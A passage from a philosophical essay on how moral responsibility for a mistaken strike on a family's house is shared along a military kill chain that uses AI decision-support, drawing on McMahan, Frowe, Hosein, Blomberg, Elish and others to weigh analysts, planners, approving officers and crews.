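Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, rejects the comparison. She imagines a bean dish in which any beans would do but only cilantro gives the right taste. The black beans are the larger ingredient, so they come closer to being sufficient for the dish, while the cilantro comes closer to being necessary. She sees no principled way to say which contributed more, and concludes that degrees of causation are an illusion. A kill chain can have the same structure. A detailed target file may supply most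 of what a strike requires, though a second analyst could have written it, while the signature adds little but perhaps only one officer is authorized to give it.

Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply that conflicting measures can both be useful. They review experiments in which people consistently grade the causes of single events. If a prize requires both a six on a die and heads on a coin, people rate the six as more of a cause because it was less likely. If either would be enough and both occur, they rate the more likely one higher. Every step in the kill chain is necessary, so people would presumably rate nomination (2 percent pass) above scheduling (21 percent) and approval (95 percent). The narrowing test gives the same order, since its scores rise as the chance of passing falls. But these findings concern how people judge causes, and Illari and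 colleagues agree with Sartorio that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility.

### Knowledge, control and authority

A person can be critical to a death without having had any reason to expect it. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a "degree of blame", the degree of responsibility an agent should expect an act to have, given what the agent believes beforehand. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live round, but none of them knows which. The man with the live round has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, yet each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. One can also calculate blame from what a person ought to have known. A doctor who never checked a patient's blood pressure may have a low degree of blame given his actual beliefs, but a high one given the beliefs he should have had.

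Suppose everyone in the example chain knows the totals but not which buildings will pass the later steps. The war planner's degree of blame for any one building is 400/100,000, or 0.4 percent. The analyst who nominates it has 20 percent, the approving officer 21 percent, and the planners who schedule it and the crew who bomb it have 100 percent. Added up over all the buildings a step covers, the total is 400 for every step. The war planner should expect as much destruction as the scheduler, but doesn't know which buildings will be destroyed.

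That calculation concerns only whether a strike will happen, not what is inside the building. The people most certain of the strike may know least about what it will hit. The crew can be certain that it is about to destroy the house without knowing that a family lives there. An analyst who has watched the house for a week may know about the family but not whether the house will reach the final list.

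Control is the practical ability to change what happens. It requires time and information as well as a reject button. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) argues for a minimum level of human agency, below which a person's presence in a part of the chain serves almost no purpose.

Engineers have tried to measure how much difference such a person makes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, model a weapon system that classifies objects while a human operator always makes the final decision. They calculate what fraction of the uncertainty about whether the system will engage an object remains once one knows the machine's classification. That fraction is the human's share of responsibility. It is 0 if the classification fully predicts the result and 1 if the classification does not help predict the result.

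If software alone had made the 2,000 nominations, and the officer had rejected 100 and added none, the officer's share would be about 4 percent. Douer and Meyer find that the human share is often low even when people have major roles, and conclude that policies of keeping "humans in the loop" can mislead. They assume a rational operator who knows how reliable the machine is, and they average over many cases. The officer could have refused, so a share of 4 percent does not mean that the officer had only 4 percent of the power to spare this family.

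For a single past event, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, compare what the person should have believed given all the evidence with what the machine's information alone, and the person's own observations alone, would have supported. The human share of the analysis is 0 if the combined belief matches the one based on the machine's information, and 1 if it matches the one based on the person's observations. They also score how reasonable the person's action was, given everything the person knew. An officer whose only evidence came from the software could therefore have contributed nothing to the assessment of the house and still have acted unreasonably by approving the strike.

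Authority is the recognized right to settle a question, and a person can have more or less of it than they have control. A technician who could corrupt a target file has some control over the strike but no right to decide on it, while President Kennedy had more authority than control over SIOP-62. Armed forces assign authority so that someone can give orders and answer for them, but assigning it doesn't give that person knowledge of every target.

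### Why the tests disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from asking different questions about the same deaths. The but-for test and the degree of responsibility concern what the strike depended on, and it depended on every post. The narrowing test concerns why the bomb fell on this family and not another. In the example, release does not narrow the choice of target, but nobody would die without it. Similarly, a campaign plan may contribute little to the choice between two houses and still be the reason either is in danger.

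The narrowing test and the contribution formula give different results because the test measures the change a step made, while the formula measures how likely the strike had become once the step was complete. The formula favors later steps because it also counts the effect of every step before them. None of these causal measures requires anyone to have understood what was happening. The knowledge test does, so its result for the crew depends heavily on whether the question is if the house will be hit or who is in it. Control and authority diverge when an armed force gives someone the right to refuse but not the time or evidence to use it well.

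The tests rarely conflict when a single soldier shoots an enemy. The soldier picks out one man from those in view, knows roughly who that man is, could hold fire and acts within the authority his superiors have given him. In the example chain, the analysts select the target, the officer permits the strike and the crew knows the bomb is about to fall. Whether any of them made a moral choice about the family depends on what that person knew and could have refused to do, and tests that measure only causation cannot settle that question.

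## Does the person who fires bear a special responsibility?

Every step in the example chain was necessary for the strike, but only the crew released the bomb. Many people would say that the crew killed the family and that the analyst, the officer and the planners did something else. Written out as an argument, the case for concentrating on the crew is short:

1. If everything else is equal, killing someone is morally worse than enabling another person to kill.
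2. The person who fires kills, while those earlier in the chain only enable the killing.
3. So the person who fires bears the gravest responsibility for the death.

The conclusion needs more support than this, because everything else is rarely equal in a kill chain. An analyst and a crew usually differ in what they know, what they want and what they could have done instead. The argument works only if the difference between killing and enabling is large enough to outweigh these other differences.

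### Killing, enabling and allowing

A person does harm by causing it directly, enables harm by giving someone else the means, opportunity or information to cause it, and allows harm by failing to prevent it. The analyst who writes up a house as a target enables its destruction, while a reviewer who passes the file without opening it comes closer to allowing it. The officer who approves the strike fits none of these descriptions well, since an order does more than give someone the means to strike.

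The legal scholar Adil Ahmad Haque states the first premise more exactly. He argues that a person must accept death rather than kill an innocent person, but need not accept death to avoid contributing indirectly to a killing that someone else will carry out, so the duty not to kill directly is stricter. He also thinks that others may inflict no more harm on a person to stop her committing a wrong than she should have accepted to avoid committing it. On this view, an innocent victim may kill a direct attacker in self-defence, but not the factory worker who made the attacker's ammunition.

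Haque uses this to protect civilians who contribute to an unjust war. People lose the protection if they effectively control the killer, as commanders may control soldiers committed to obeying them, or if they carry out the attack jointly with others. Someone who drives fighters to an ambush is liable even though she shoots nobody, because her role is integral to a coordinated operation. An analyst who prepares the coordinates for tonight's strike seems to have a role at least as integral as the driver's. Haque's distinction does little to separate a bomber crew from the rest of the targeting staff, though it may separate the crew from a munitions worker.

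It would also be strange if much depended on who performs the last act, because an armed force can reassign it to someone else. Suppose an officer approves strikes and a missile crew launches them, until engineers connect the approval screen directly to the launcher. The officer has the same file and the same reasons as before, but her click now kills people when it used to authorize others to kill them. She may need to take more care because no crew is left to notice a mistake, but that is because of the added risk, not because killing is worse than enabling.

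The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2012), in *Individual Liability in War*, accepts that doing harm is worse than allowing it when other things are equal, but argues that a special duty can make allowing harm as bad as doing it. In his view, parents who let their child starve have not killed the child, but what they did is morally equivalent to murder because they had a duty to feed the child. He reasons similarly about a soldier who is ordered to protect innocent people and disobeys. A reviewer whose job is to catch mistaken targets is in a comparable position, so it is a weak excuse that he only failed to stop the strike.

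### Liability without firing

A person is liable to defensive force if they have forfeited their right against it. In *The Ethics of Killing in War*, McMahan argues that posing an unjust threat is neither necessary nor sufficient for liability. He imagines a villain who kidnaps a woman and implants a device in her brain that irresistibly directs her to kill you. The villain then has an accident and ends up on a respirator, unable to call her off. As she approaches, you can either shoot her or escape in the villain's electric car, which will run only if you take the battery from his respirator. McMahan thinks that if you kill one of them, it must be the villain, because he is responsible for the fact that someone has to die, even though he no longer threatens you.

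McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, develops this into a general account. On this account, a person is liable to defensive killing if he is morally responsible, through action that lacks objective justification, for a threat of unjust harm. Harm is unjust if the victim is not liable to it and has not consented to it. Otsuka (2013), in *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing*, stresses that liability depends on responsibility rather than blameworthiness.

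The account covers people far removed from the final act. In one case, an official supplies dishonest legal arguments for permitting torture. An innocent prisoner may inflict proportionate harm on him if that would prevent her torture, even though somebody else would carry it out. The mother of a murderer, by contrast, isn't responsible for his attack just because she chose to have a child. McMahan says she has the wrong sort of connection to the attack, but does not try to determine which sorts make someone responsible. It is therefore unclear on this account whether people near the beginning of a kill chain are responsible.

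Two other cases help in judging the crew's responsibility. In the first, a careful driver in a well-maintained car loses control through bad luck and is about to hit a pedestrian. McMahan holds that the driver is liable to defensive killing because he chose to drive, knowing that driving carries a small risk to others. In the second, a villain has secretly rigged a stranger's phone so that pressing "send" will set off a bomb. The stranger isn't liable, because using a phone isn't risky and he could not have foreseen the explosion. McMahan used to assume that anyone who causes harm through voluntary action is at least slightly responsible for it, but he gave up that assumption because of cases like this.

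The driver's case also shows why blame, liability to defensive force and the duty to compensate should be kept separate. He is blameless, but the pedestrian may kill him if she has no less harmful way to save her life. If he only injures her, tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, does not make him pay, though McMahan thinks it would be fairer if it did. So the family might have been permitted to shoot down a bomber even if its crew was blameless. After the explosion, nobody can defend the family from that strike, and the remaining questions are about blame and compensation.

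McMahan describes a pilot in a just war who bombs a military facility, foreseeing that the explosion will kill innocent civilians across a neutral border, in numbers proportionate to the military gain. The pilot is not liable because he acts with justification, though the civilians may still defend themselves because his bomb would wrong them. A strike on a house that contains only a family has no such justification, even if the target file looked convincing.

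Being the one who fires might still affect what a victim may do in self-defence. In *Nonresponsible Killers*, McMahan (2018) considers child soldiers who are not responsible for the threat they pose, because a militia has abducted, deceived and drugged them. He concedes that common sense permits a soldier to kill such a child in self-defence, but argues that this is normally wrong if it would save only one person. Helen Frowe, to whom he is replying, thinks it is often permissible, and that it matters morally whether a person is going to kill the victim or merely endangers him. If she is right, a victim might be permitted to do more to stop a blameless crew than a blameless bystander, but this would not show that the crew was more responsible for the death.

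### Using another person's act

Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, gives a different reason for judging the later agent more severely. Suppose an employee carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a ride and damages some property. The employee gave the vandal an opportunity but could not make her steal the bulldozer. By taking it, she made him a contributor to the damage, so its victims may now demand compensation from him. She used his mistake for an end he rejected. Bazargan-Forward concludes that she wronged both the property's owners and the employee.

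The additional wrong can change what others may do to the vandal. Suppose preventing the damage would not by itself justify breaking her wrist. But stopping her would also keep the employee from becoming accountable, and that might make the injury proportionate.

This is separate from the fact that later acts usually carry more risk, as they do in the example chain. Bazargan-Forward points out that the order can be reversed. To adapt his numbers, suppose a planner issues a mission that has a 95 percent chance of going to a reckless crew and otherwise goes to a careful one. The reckless crew would kill civilians 95 percent of the time, and the careful crew 5 percent. Issuing the mission creates about a 90 percent risk of civilian deaths. If the careful crew gets the mission and kills civilians, the planner took a much greater risk than the crew did.

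Some kill chains resemble the bulldozer case. An analyst might mark a house for further surveillance, and an officer might then order a strike based on that mark. The officer has used the analyst's work for something the analyst did not want, and has wronged the analyst as well as the people in the house.

But the argument requires the earlier agent to reject the wrongful end, or at least be disposed to reject it. If a planner makes militants' homes a category of target and accepts that families will die in them, a crew that bombs one of those homes does what he wanted. He therefore has no complaint, and the crew has not committed a second wrong. Bazargan-Forward assumes in his main argument that neither agent intends the harm, and he allows that a difference in intentions can make the earlier agent more accountable.

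The case is harder if the planner wanted to kill a militant and would have cancelled the strike had he known that only a family was there. He does reject what happened. But if the crew shares his mistake, it is not using him for any purpose of its own, so it is difficult to see how it wrongs him.

In an armed force, the earlier agent may use the later one. Bazargan-Forward holds that an earlier act never by itself makes the later agent responsible, since the later agent still has to choose. But the Bomber Command crews who destroyed Würzburg believed something false about the city when they made their choice, and their commanders could have corrected them. The crews seem to have a complaint much like the employee's.

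### Acting for someone else

A crew might reply that it only acted for its commander. The philosopher Frances Kamm defends a strong version of this idea, which McMahan disputes in *Responsibility, Permissibility, and Vicarious Agency* (2010). Kamm claims that responsibility for an act's bad effects can sometimes pass entirely from the agent to the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. Responsibility here means blame and accountability, since the agent still causes the harm. She also claims that this shift can affect whether the agent's act is permissible.

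Kamm's main example comes from Bernard Williams. An army captain is about to execute twenty innocent people, but offers to free nineteen if a traveler named Jim shoots one. Kamm thinks that if Jim accepts, the captain is fully responsible for the death. But she thinks Jim would keep some of the responsibility if he learned from a brain scanner that the captain was willing to make this deal and shot someone without waiting for the offer. McMahan objects that Jim would be doing the same thing for the same reasons in both cases, and doubts that the captain can determine who is to blame by choosing whether to make the offer. If Kamm were right, Jim would have some reason to wait for an offer even at the risk of having to kill two people instead of one.

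Kamm's other example is closer to military service. A lawyer evicts a poor tenant on behalf of a landlord, and Kamm says that only the landlord is responsible for the harm. McMahan answers that the landlord has a right not to be stopped from evicting the tenant but no moral permission to do it, and so has no permission to pass on to the lawyer. The lawyer, who could resign, acts wrongly, though the requirements of his profession may excuse him.

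A crew can't resign in mid-flight and may face punishment for refusing, so it may have a better excuse than the lawyer. But it doesn't have Jim's justification, because bombing the wrong house doesn't save nineteen other people. McMahan also assumes that a soldier may refuse an unjust order even when the wrong is fairly small. He suspects that people who rely on a transfer of responsibility are often deceiving themselves. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, some reluctant subjects kept inflicting what they believed was serious harm on innocent people after the experimenters claimed responsibility for it. McMahan notes that experimenters have no special expertise in judging who is morally responsible.

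Kamm and McMahan disagree, but neither view supports a special focus on the person who fires. On Kamm's view, that person can be relieved of all responsibility. McMahan holds that the crew remains partly responsible, but that this does not make the commander any less responsible.

### Three crews

Imagine three versions of the case, each with a different crew ordered to destroy the family's house. A missile crew gets only coordinates and a launch time. A pilot sees the house for a few seconds and notices children in the yard. A drone crew watches from early morning and sees the same children go in and out all day. In all three, the crew fires and the family dies.

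All three crews kill the family directly, so the difference between killing and enabling can't explain why the drone crew seems so much worse than the missile crew. Haque's stricter duty can't explain it either, because it applies to all three. The crews differ in what they know. On McMahan's view, responsibility is a matter of degree, and excuses such as blameless ignorance and duress can reduce it.

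Anyone who launches a missile can foresee that it may kill the wrong people, so the missile crew is more like the careful driver than the stranger with the rigged phone. Unlike the driver, though, the crew intends to destroy whatever is at the coordinates. If the crew had no reason to doubt the file, it may be blameless and still liable to defensive force. An analyst who entered the address carelessly is also responsible for the threat, and is at fault. If the family could save itself by harming either the crew or the analyst, the case of the villain on the respirator suggests that it should harm the analyst.

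The pilot has evidence that the analyst and the officer may never have seen. Releasing the bomb without questioning the order would be the pilot's own fault, in addition to any fault in the file, and the law may require the pilot to break off the attack. But the pilot may not be able to tell in a few seconds whether the house is also a command post, and might reasonably believe that the planners had already taken the children into account. How far that belief excuses the pilot depends on how much reason the pilot had to trust the planners.

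The drone crew can't claim it didn't know about the children, and it had hours to report them. Suppose the commander ordered the strike believing no children were there and would have cancelled it if told otherwise. If the crew says nothing and fires, it uses his order for a killing he would have rejected, so it commits the additional wrong that Bazargan-Forward describes. If it reports the children and the commander repeats the order, he knows what the crew knows, and both are responsible unless Kamm is right that the crew's share of responsibility can pass to him.

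If the crew stays silent, it may well bear the gravest responsibility of anyone in the chain, as the original argument concluded. But suppose the video had gone to an analyst in another building while the crew saw only coordinates. An analyst who watched the children all day and said nothing would bear more responsibility than the crew that fired.

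## Does a final human approval relieve those who acted earlier?

Armed forces that use AI decision-support systems stress that a person approves each strike. This describes the procedure, but it can also be used to assign responsibility. On this view, because an officer chose to approve a strike on a family's house, the officer decided that the family would die, and the planners and analysts did not. The argument relies on the intervening-choice principle, that a later person's free and informed choice relieves earlier contributors of responsibility for the harm.

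### The legal and moral versions

The best-known legal version comes from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law*, which Bazargan-Forward quotes. They write that a second person's intervention normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility if it meets these conditions:

- The later act is free, deliberate and informed.
- The later person does not act in concert with the first.
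- The later person intends the harm that occurs or recklessly courts it, which roughly means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk of it.

Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another’s Free Intentional Action*, quotes a fuller account of freedom from the legal scholar Glanville Williams. Williams requires the later person to be a sane adult who fully knows what he is doing and is not acting under intimidation, or under other pressure or stress caused by the first person's conduct.

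In 1981 the philosopher Alan Gewirth gave a moral version, the "principle of the intervening action", which Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022) sets out. Under this principle, a person loses moral responsibility for a harm if someone else acts in between, knows the relevant circumstances, and intends the harm or causes it through recklessness. His reason is that the later act is closer to the harm and, unlike the earlier one, is sufficient for it. He does not require the two people to be acting separately. In his example, terrorists threaten to blow up a city unless a man named Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth thinks Abrams must refuse, and that if the city is destroyed, the terrorists are responsible and Abrams is not.

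Under either version of the principle, responsibility does not necessarily rest with the officer who approves a strike. A crew still has to release the weapon, so the approval is not sufficient for anyone's death. If the crew knew that only a family was in the house and fired anyway, Gewirth's principle would relieve the officer as well as the planners. A defender of the principle can hold the officer alone responsible only if the crew acted in ignorance, as a missile crew given only coordinates might.

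### An officer with a score and a map

Suppose the officer in the example chain saw the house as a dot on a map, beside a score of 87 out of 100 for the likelihood that its occupant was a militant. The officer approved the strike, and only the family was inside. The officer belonged to the same command as the planners who had permitted strikes on militants' homes and the staff who had decided what the screen would show.

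The approval was deliberate, at least in the sense that the officer meant to give it. It was probably free too, since nobody threatened the officer and the screen had a reject button. Military discipline alone doesn't make an act unfree, or we could never blame a soldier for obeying a criminal order. But on Williams's account, an act isn't free if it was done under pressure that the earlier person caused, and planners cause such pressure when they demand more strikes in a day than officers have time to examine. Planners who leave an officer ten seconds for each file therefore have a weak argument that the officer chose freely.

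The approval wasn't informed, because the score did not show what evidence it was based on, how often scores of 87 were wrong or who was in the house. The officer did not know the circumstance that mattered most, and therefore fails Gewirth's test as well. Other people in the command had chosen how much the officer would see. If an uninformed approval relieved them, they could escape responsibility by withholding information from the person who approves.

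An officer who knew that many such scores were wrong and approved without asking anything may have recklessly courted the harm. An officer who reasonably believed that analysts had already checked the house was not reckless and did not intend to kill a family, so that officer does not meet the condition. The less the planners tell the officer about the error rate, the less likely the officer is to meet it.

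The condition about acting in concert fails however much the officer knows. In *Justifying Harm*, Rodin considers a similar principle for self-defence, that victims should normally direct force at the person whose act is closest to the threat. He accepts that this is plausible only if the closest agent can be an institution, so that in war people may use force against anyone in the chain of command and not just those who fire the guns. He suggests that a strong shared intention to bring about harm unites these people. The command's members jointly carried out the strike, and the family died because it went ahead as they had arranged. They therefore acted in concert even if, as a planner might object, their shared intention was to kill militants and nobody agreed to kill a family.

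The planners therefore can't rely on the principle for this strike, even if it is true. That doesn't make them guilty, because the principle can only remove responsibility that someone would otherwise have. A planner who carefully chose a lawful category and had good reason to trust the analysts may have had very little responsibility to begin with.

### Why people believe the principle

According to Bazargan-Forward, the legal scholar Sanford Kadish thought the principle reflects "an ingrained view of the world" but found the source of that view "a bit mysterious". Some evidence suggests that the view is widespread. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, argues that experimental psychology supports the two main ideas in Hart and Honoré's account of causation, which concern abnormal events and human choices. If so, judges who appeal to common sense are describing how people actually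 pick out causes, though people could reason this way and still be wrong about who is to blame.

Hart and Honoré defended their view by arguing that a free act begins with the person who performs it, not with earlier events. On this view, the planners didn't cause the officer's approval. Blomberg replies that this would make ordinary conversation hard to understand, since someone who asks for directions causes another person to give them freely. He also describes a man who has the antidote that could save a poisoned victim. It is up to him whether the poison kills, but if he does nothing, the poisoner has still caused the death. An officer with a reject button is in much the same position as the man with the antidote.

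Gewirth's version also gives strange results outside the case he designed it for. Green (2007), in *Gewirth’s absolutism*, asks what would follow if Abrams refused a much less important demand. If the terrorists had only wanted him to shave his head, for example, the principle would still clear him of all responsibility for the destruction of the city. According to notes from Pomona College, if Abrams gave in and tortured his mother, the principle would make him wholly responsible for her death, although the terrorists had forced the choice on him. By the same logic, commanders who pressed an officer to approve an attack on civilians would escape responsibility as long as the officer knew what the target was.

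### Does responsibility shrink with each person?

The philosopher Adam Hosein defends a weaker version. He proposes that people bear less responsibility for a harm the further back they are in the chain of actions leading to it, and that this affects their liability to defensive force. The reduction depends on how many other people act in between and how freely they do so. Hosein is mainly concerned with civilians who contribute to an unjust war. He thinks most of them are not responsible enough to be liable to lethal force, because so many soldiers, officers and politicians usually stand between them and the killing.

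Helen Frowe had already offered two cases against the idea that a later person's choice removes liability. In one, a man lends his gun to a friend who has said he will use it to kill someone. In the other, a Nazi officer orders a mayor to shoot a citizen and threatens to shoot more people if he refuses. Frowe argues that the victims may kill the lender and the Nazi in self-defence. Hosein agrees, because a single intervening person makes little difference and the mayor is hardly acting freely. Hosein's view therefore relieves planners least when the people after them have the least freedom. An analyst, a reviewer, a lawyer, an officer and a crew may all act after the planner, but each reduces the planner's responsibility only slightly if they merely pass on what they receive.

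Frowe replies that intervening choices do not reduce responsibility at all. She uses a case called Bomb to distinguish two meanings of "intervening choice". One person designs a bomb, another builds it, and a British airman drops it on a German factory. A German airman then bombs a British factory in retaliation. The British airman triggered the retaliation but didn't provide the means for it, and Frowe sets such cases aside. Her argument is about people who provide the means for someone else's act, as the designer and the builder do. Planners and analysts also provide such means.

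In a hypothetical case called Fuel, ten people find a tiny fire in a house and decide to make it a big one. They stand in a line and pass logs along it, and the person at the end throws them on the fire. All ten know that the owner is trapped inside and will die if the fire grows. She can save herself only by killing one of them, and killing any one would be enough. On Hosein's view, the people further from the fire are less responsible, and if the line is long enough, those at the far end are not liable to be killed. Frowe finds it implausible that the owner may kill the second or third person but not the eighth or ninth.

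Frowe then rearranges the group. In Circle, the same ten people stand around the fire and each throws logs on it. All ten now threaten the owner directly, so Hosein must say that the owner may kill any of them. Frowe thinks this decisively undermines his view, because the group's liability can't depend on whether its members stand in a line or a circle. Similarly, the staff who develop, approve and schedule a target might pass the file from desk to desk or sit at one table, and it would be odd if the arrangement changed how responsible they were.

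One possible reply is that the ten are working as a team, and that distance matters only when people are not working together. Frowe offers her case Informant in response. Albert discovers that his neighbours are hiding Beth, who is Jewish, and plans to tell the Nazi authorities. A desk officer will pass on the report, a superior will order a raid, others will capture Beth and put her on a train, and she will die in a camp. Albert neither controls these people nor takes part in the raid. Frowe still thinks it is permissible for Beth to kill him to stop him informing, or even after he has informed, if that would help her escape.

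Informant is strong evidence that several later decisions need not reduce a person's responsibility. But Albert knows what will happen to Beth. An analyst who passes an address up a similar chain, believing that a militant lives there, doesn't know that a family will die. Frowe's cases keep knowledge equal so that only position differs, whereas people in a real kill chain usually differ in both.

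One of Rodin's cases seems to favor Hosein. A health minister's criminal fraud causes a financial crisis, which leads a hospital to release a dangerous psychopath, who then attacks you. Rodin thinks you may kill the psychopath but not the minister, even if killing either would save you and the minister is more responsible. But the case is complicated by how you would kill the minister, which is either by using him as a human shield or by riding over him to escape. Rodin himself suggests that killing a distant person may be harder to justify because it often means using him in this way. He admits that it is not easy to find a good theory of why distance should matter in itself.

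Rodin also makes an exception for people who intend the harm. A cutler isn't liable when somebody attacks a victim with an ordinary knife he made, but he may be if he designed the blade to pierce that victim's protective clothing. On Rodin's view, then, the later decisions of Harris and his crews would not have protected the people who wrote the 1942 directive on civilian morale from liability.

### Foreseeability and necessity

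Frowe instead thinks distant contributors seem less responsible because they often can't foresee the harm. A shop assistant who sells a gun later used in a robbery knows much less than someone who lends the robber a gun for that purpose. Kadish argued that a harm becomes less probable when it requires a second person to act. Frowe answers that extra people can also make a result more likely, as when four relay runners carry a baton further than one could alone.

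A low probability of harm is also a poor excuse for someone who wants the harm to happen. In Frowe's case Bullets, a man who intends to kill an enemy finds his fully loaded revolver heavy and takes out one bullet. He fires once and kills the enemy. Removing the bullet made the death less likely, but he is no less responsible for it.

Her other explanation is necessity. Killing the maker of a roadside bomb may be wrong if there is still time to capture the people who will plant it. But there is the same reason to wait if the bomb maker intends to drive for several days and plant it herself, even though nobody else has to act. Necessity affects what others may do to stop the bomb maker, not how responsible she is. The planners' responsibility after a strike depends only on foreseeability.

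Those who acted earlier may not be helped much by arguing that the harm was unforeseeable. In the example chain, a war planner could expect 400 strikes, even though a strike on any particular building was very unlikely. If one in ten nominated buildings was not a military target, and later checks were no more likely to remove a bad nomination than a good one, about 40 strikes would hit the wrong building. A planner who knew how rarely the officer rejected a nomination could hardly claim that the approvals were unpredictable.

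### Full blame for another person's act

Blomberg goes further than Frowe by arguing that a person can be fully to blame for what someone else freely does. He compares two cases in which Stringer tries to bring about the death of his enemy, Mouzone. In Lone Killer, Stringer shoots at Mouzone, knowing that he has an 80 percent chance of killing him, and succeeds. In Testimony, Stringer truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Stringer wants Omar to take revenge and knows there is an 80 percent chance that Mouzone will die as a result. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and does so.

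In both cases, Stringer directly controls only his own body. He moves a finger in one case and his mouth in the other, and the rest depends on the world around him. He acts wrongly because he intends and foresees Mouzone's death, which then happens in roughly the way he expected. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is equally to blame for the killing in both cases. Omar is also fully to blame, because one person's blame does not reduce another's.

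The argument requires us to blame people for results they don't completely control, and some philosophers reject that. They would blame Stringer only for what he tried to do. Others object that a free person is a less reliable means than a gun, since Omar might see a police car outside Mouzone's house and turn back. Blomberg answers that Stringer's responsibility depends on whether he could foresee the death. He adds that hierarchies usually make other people's actions easier to foresee. If Stringer led a criminal organization and ordered a subordinate to kill Mouzone, few people would doubt that Stringer was responsible.

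As far as Blomberg knows, no legal system would hold Stringer criminally responsible in Testimony. But if he had tricked Omar with false evidence, a German court could convict both men as perpetrators of the same murder under a doctrine called "the perpetrator behind the perpetrator". Blomberg allows that courts may have practical reasons to excuse Stringer when he told the truth, since it is hard to establish afterwards what he knew and wanted.

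The most important limit on applying Blomberg's argument to a kill chain is that Stringer intends the death. Blomberg thinks that people who recklessly or negligently lead others to do wrong are also to blame, but only partly. A planner who wants militants dead and accepts a high rate of mistakes is therefore less to blame for the family's deaths than one who wants families to die. The planner's blame would be reduced in the same way if the planner launched the missiles personally with the same aims and knowledge, so the officer's approval is not what reduces it.

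### An officer who knows

The principle is most convincing when the approving officer has everything that the officer with the score and the map lacked. In a hypothetical case, the officer has a whole day, continuous video of the house and a lawyer to consult, and has refused strikes before without penalty. An analyst carelessly entered the wrong address, so the file lists the house as a militant's home. The officer notices the mistake, sees that only a family lives there, and approves the strike anyway out of hatred for the people in that district.

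The approval is free, deliberate and informed, and the officer intends the deaths. The officer isn't acting with the planners in any relevant sense, because they ordered staff to reject civilian targets and the officer secretly disobeyed. It would be unfair to blame planners who wrote a clear rule, provided time and evidence, and checked that officers followed it. The analyst also has a good defence, because careless addresses are dangerous because they mislead people, and this one misled nobody who mattered to the decision. On Bazargan-Forward's view, the officer has even wronged the analyst.

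But foreseeability gives the same result, because neither the planners nor the analyst had reason to expect a murder. We can test the two explanations by changing what the planners knew. Suppose they had learned that this officer had knowingly approved strikes on two civilian houses the month before, and they kept the officer in the post because the work was getting done. The officer's choice is just as free and informed as before, so the intervening-choice principle would still relieve the planners, yet they seem clearly responsible. The principle is therefore better as a rule of thumb than as a basic moral truth. A free and informed wrong by a later person often relieves earlier people because they could not reasonably have expected it.

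### The moral crumple zone

The opposite mistake is to blame the last human for a system that person could barely control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

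One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators wrongly inferred that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed "human error", but managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

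In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but it had not yet replaced them on that aircraft. Similarly, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had looked down before the crash. The software had failed to recognize the pedestrian, and the car's automatic braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving.

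In Elish's account, blame falls on the human operator because of how the rules assign responsibility, even when nobody is looking for a scapegoat. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it, however much of the flying a computer does. Under the certification standards she describes, an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. When a handover goes badly without a mechanical fault, only the pilot can officially have failed. If a rule gives an officer the final decision on every strike, the officer could be blamed for a mistaken strike in the same way.

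Her evidence consists of a few well-known accidents and the American news coverage of them, so it can't show how often this happens. She also discusses a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerized radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could tell that something was wrong only when patients felt pain, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard about the accidents. An approving officer may be easier to blame than those technicians, because the officer's name is on the order and the deaths may be news within hours.

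An armed force might try to avoid the problem by having officers accept responsibility when they take the post. In *The Dissipation of Liability*, Kelly similarly argues that soldiers can volunteer to take on liability to be attacked on behalf of civilians, because morality rests on social agreement, as money does. Frowe had already objected that it would be very odd if people who pose an unjust threat could decide among themselves which of them their victim may harm. Her objection applies at least as well to blame. An officer can agree to answer for a strike at an inquiry, but this doesn't change what the planners knew when they set the pace and designed the screen, and the family never agreed to it.

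The officer with the score and the map may also be at fault. Three Mile Island's operators were trying to prevent a disaster, whereas this officer was asked to authorize a killing and could see how little information was on the screen. If the officer had time to ask for video of the house, or could have refused to approve the strike until someone provided it, the officer was at fault for approving the strike without it, and the planners were at fault for designing a process that made this easy.

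## What can a human reviewer decide?

A reviewer is anyone who checks a nominated target and can pass or reject it, whether or not they can also authorize the strike. The officer who saw a dot on a map and a score of 87 could reject the target, but had almost no information on the screen for deciding whether to do so. If reviewers simply pass whatever reaches them, then someone earlier in the chain chose the family's house, regardless of whose name is on the approval.

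### What a real approval requires

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) describes two conditions that theories of moral responsibility usually include. The epistemic condition requires that a person understand the situation well enough, and the causal condition requires that their actions contribute to the outcome.

To understand a target, a reviewer needs evidence besides the recommendation. If the software nominates a house, the house's high score adds little, because the nomination already implied that the software rated it highly. Video of the house, or the intercepted call that raised the score, could give the reviewer a reason to disagree. The reviewer also needs time to examine this material and the skill to interpret it, since a lawyer who can't read infrared imagery gains little from an hour with it.

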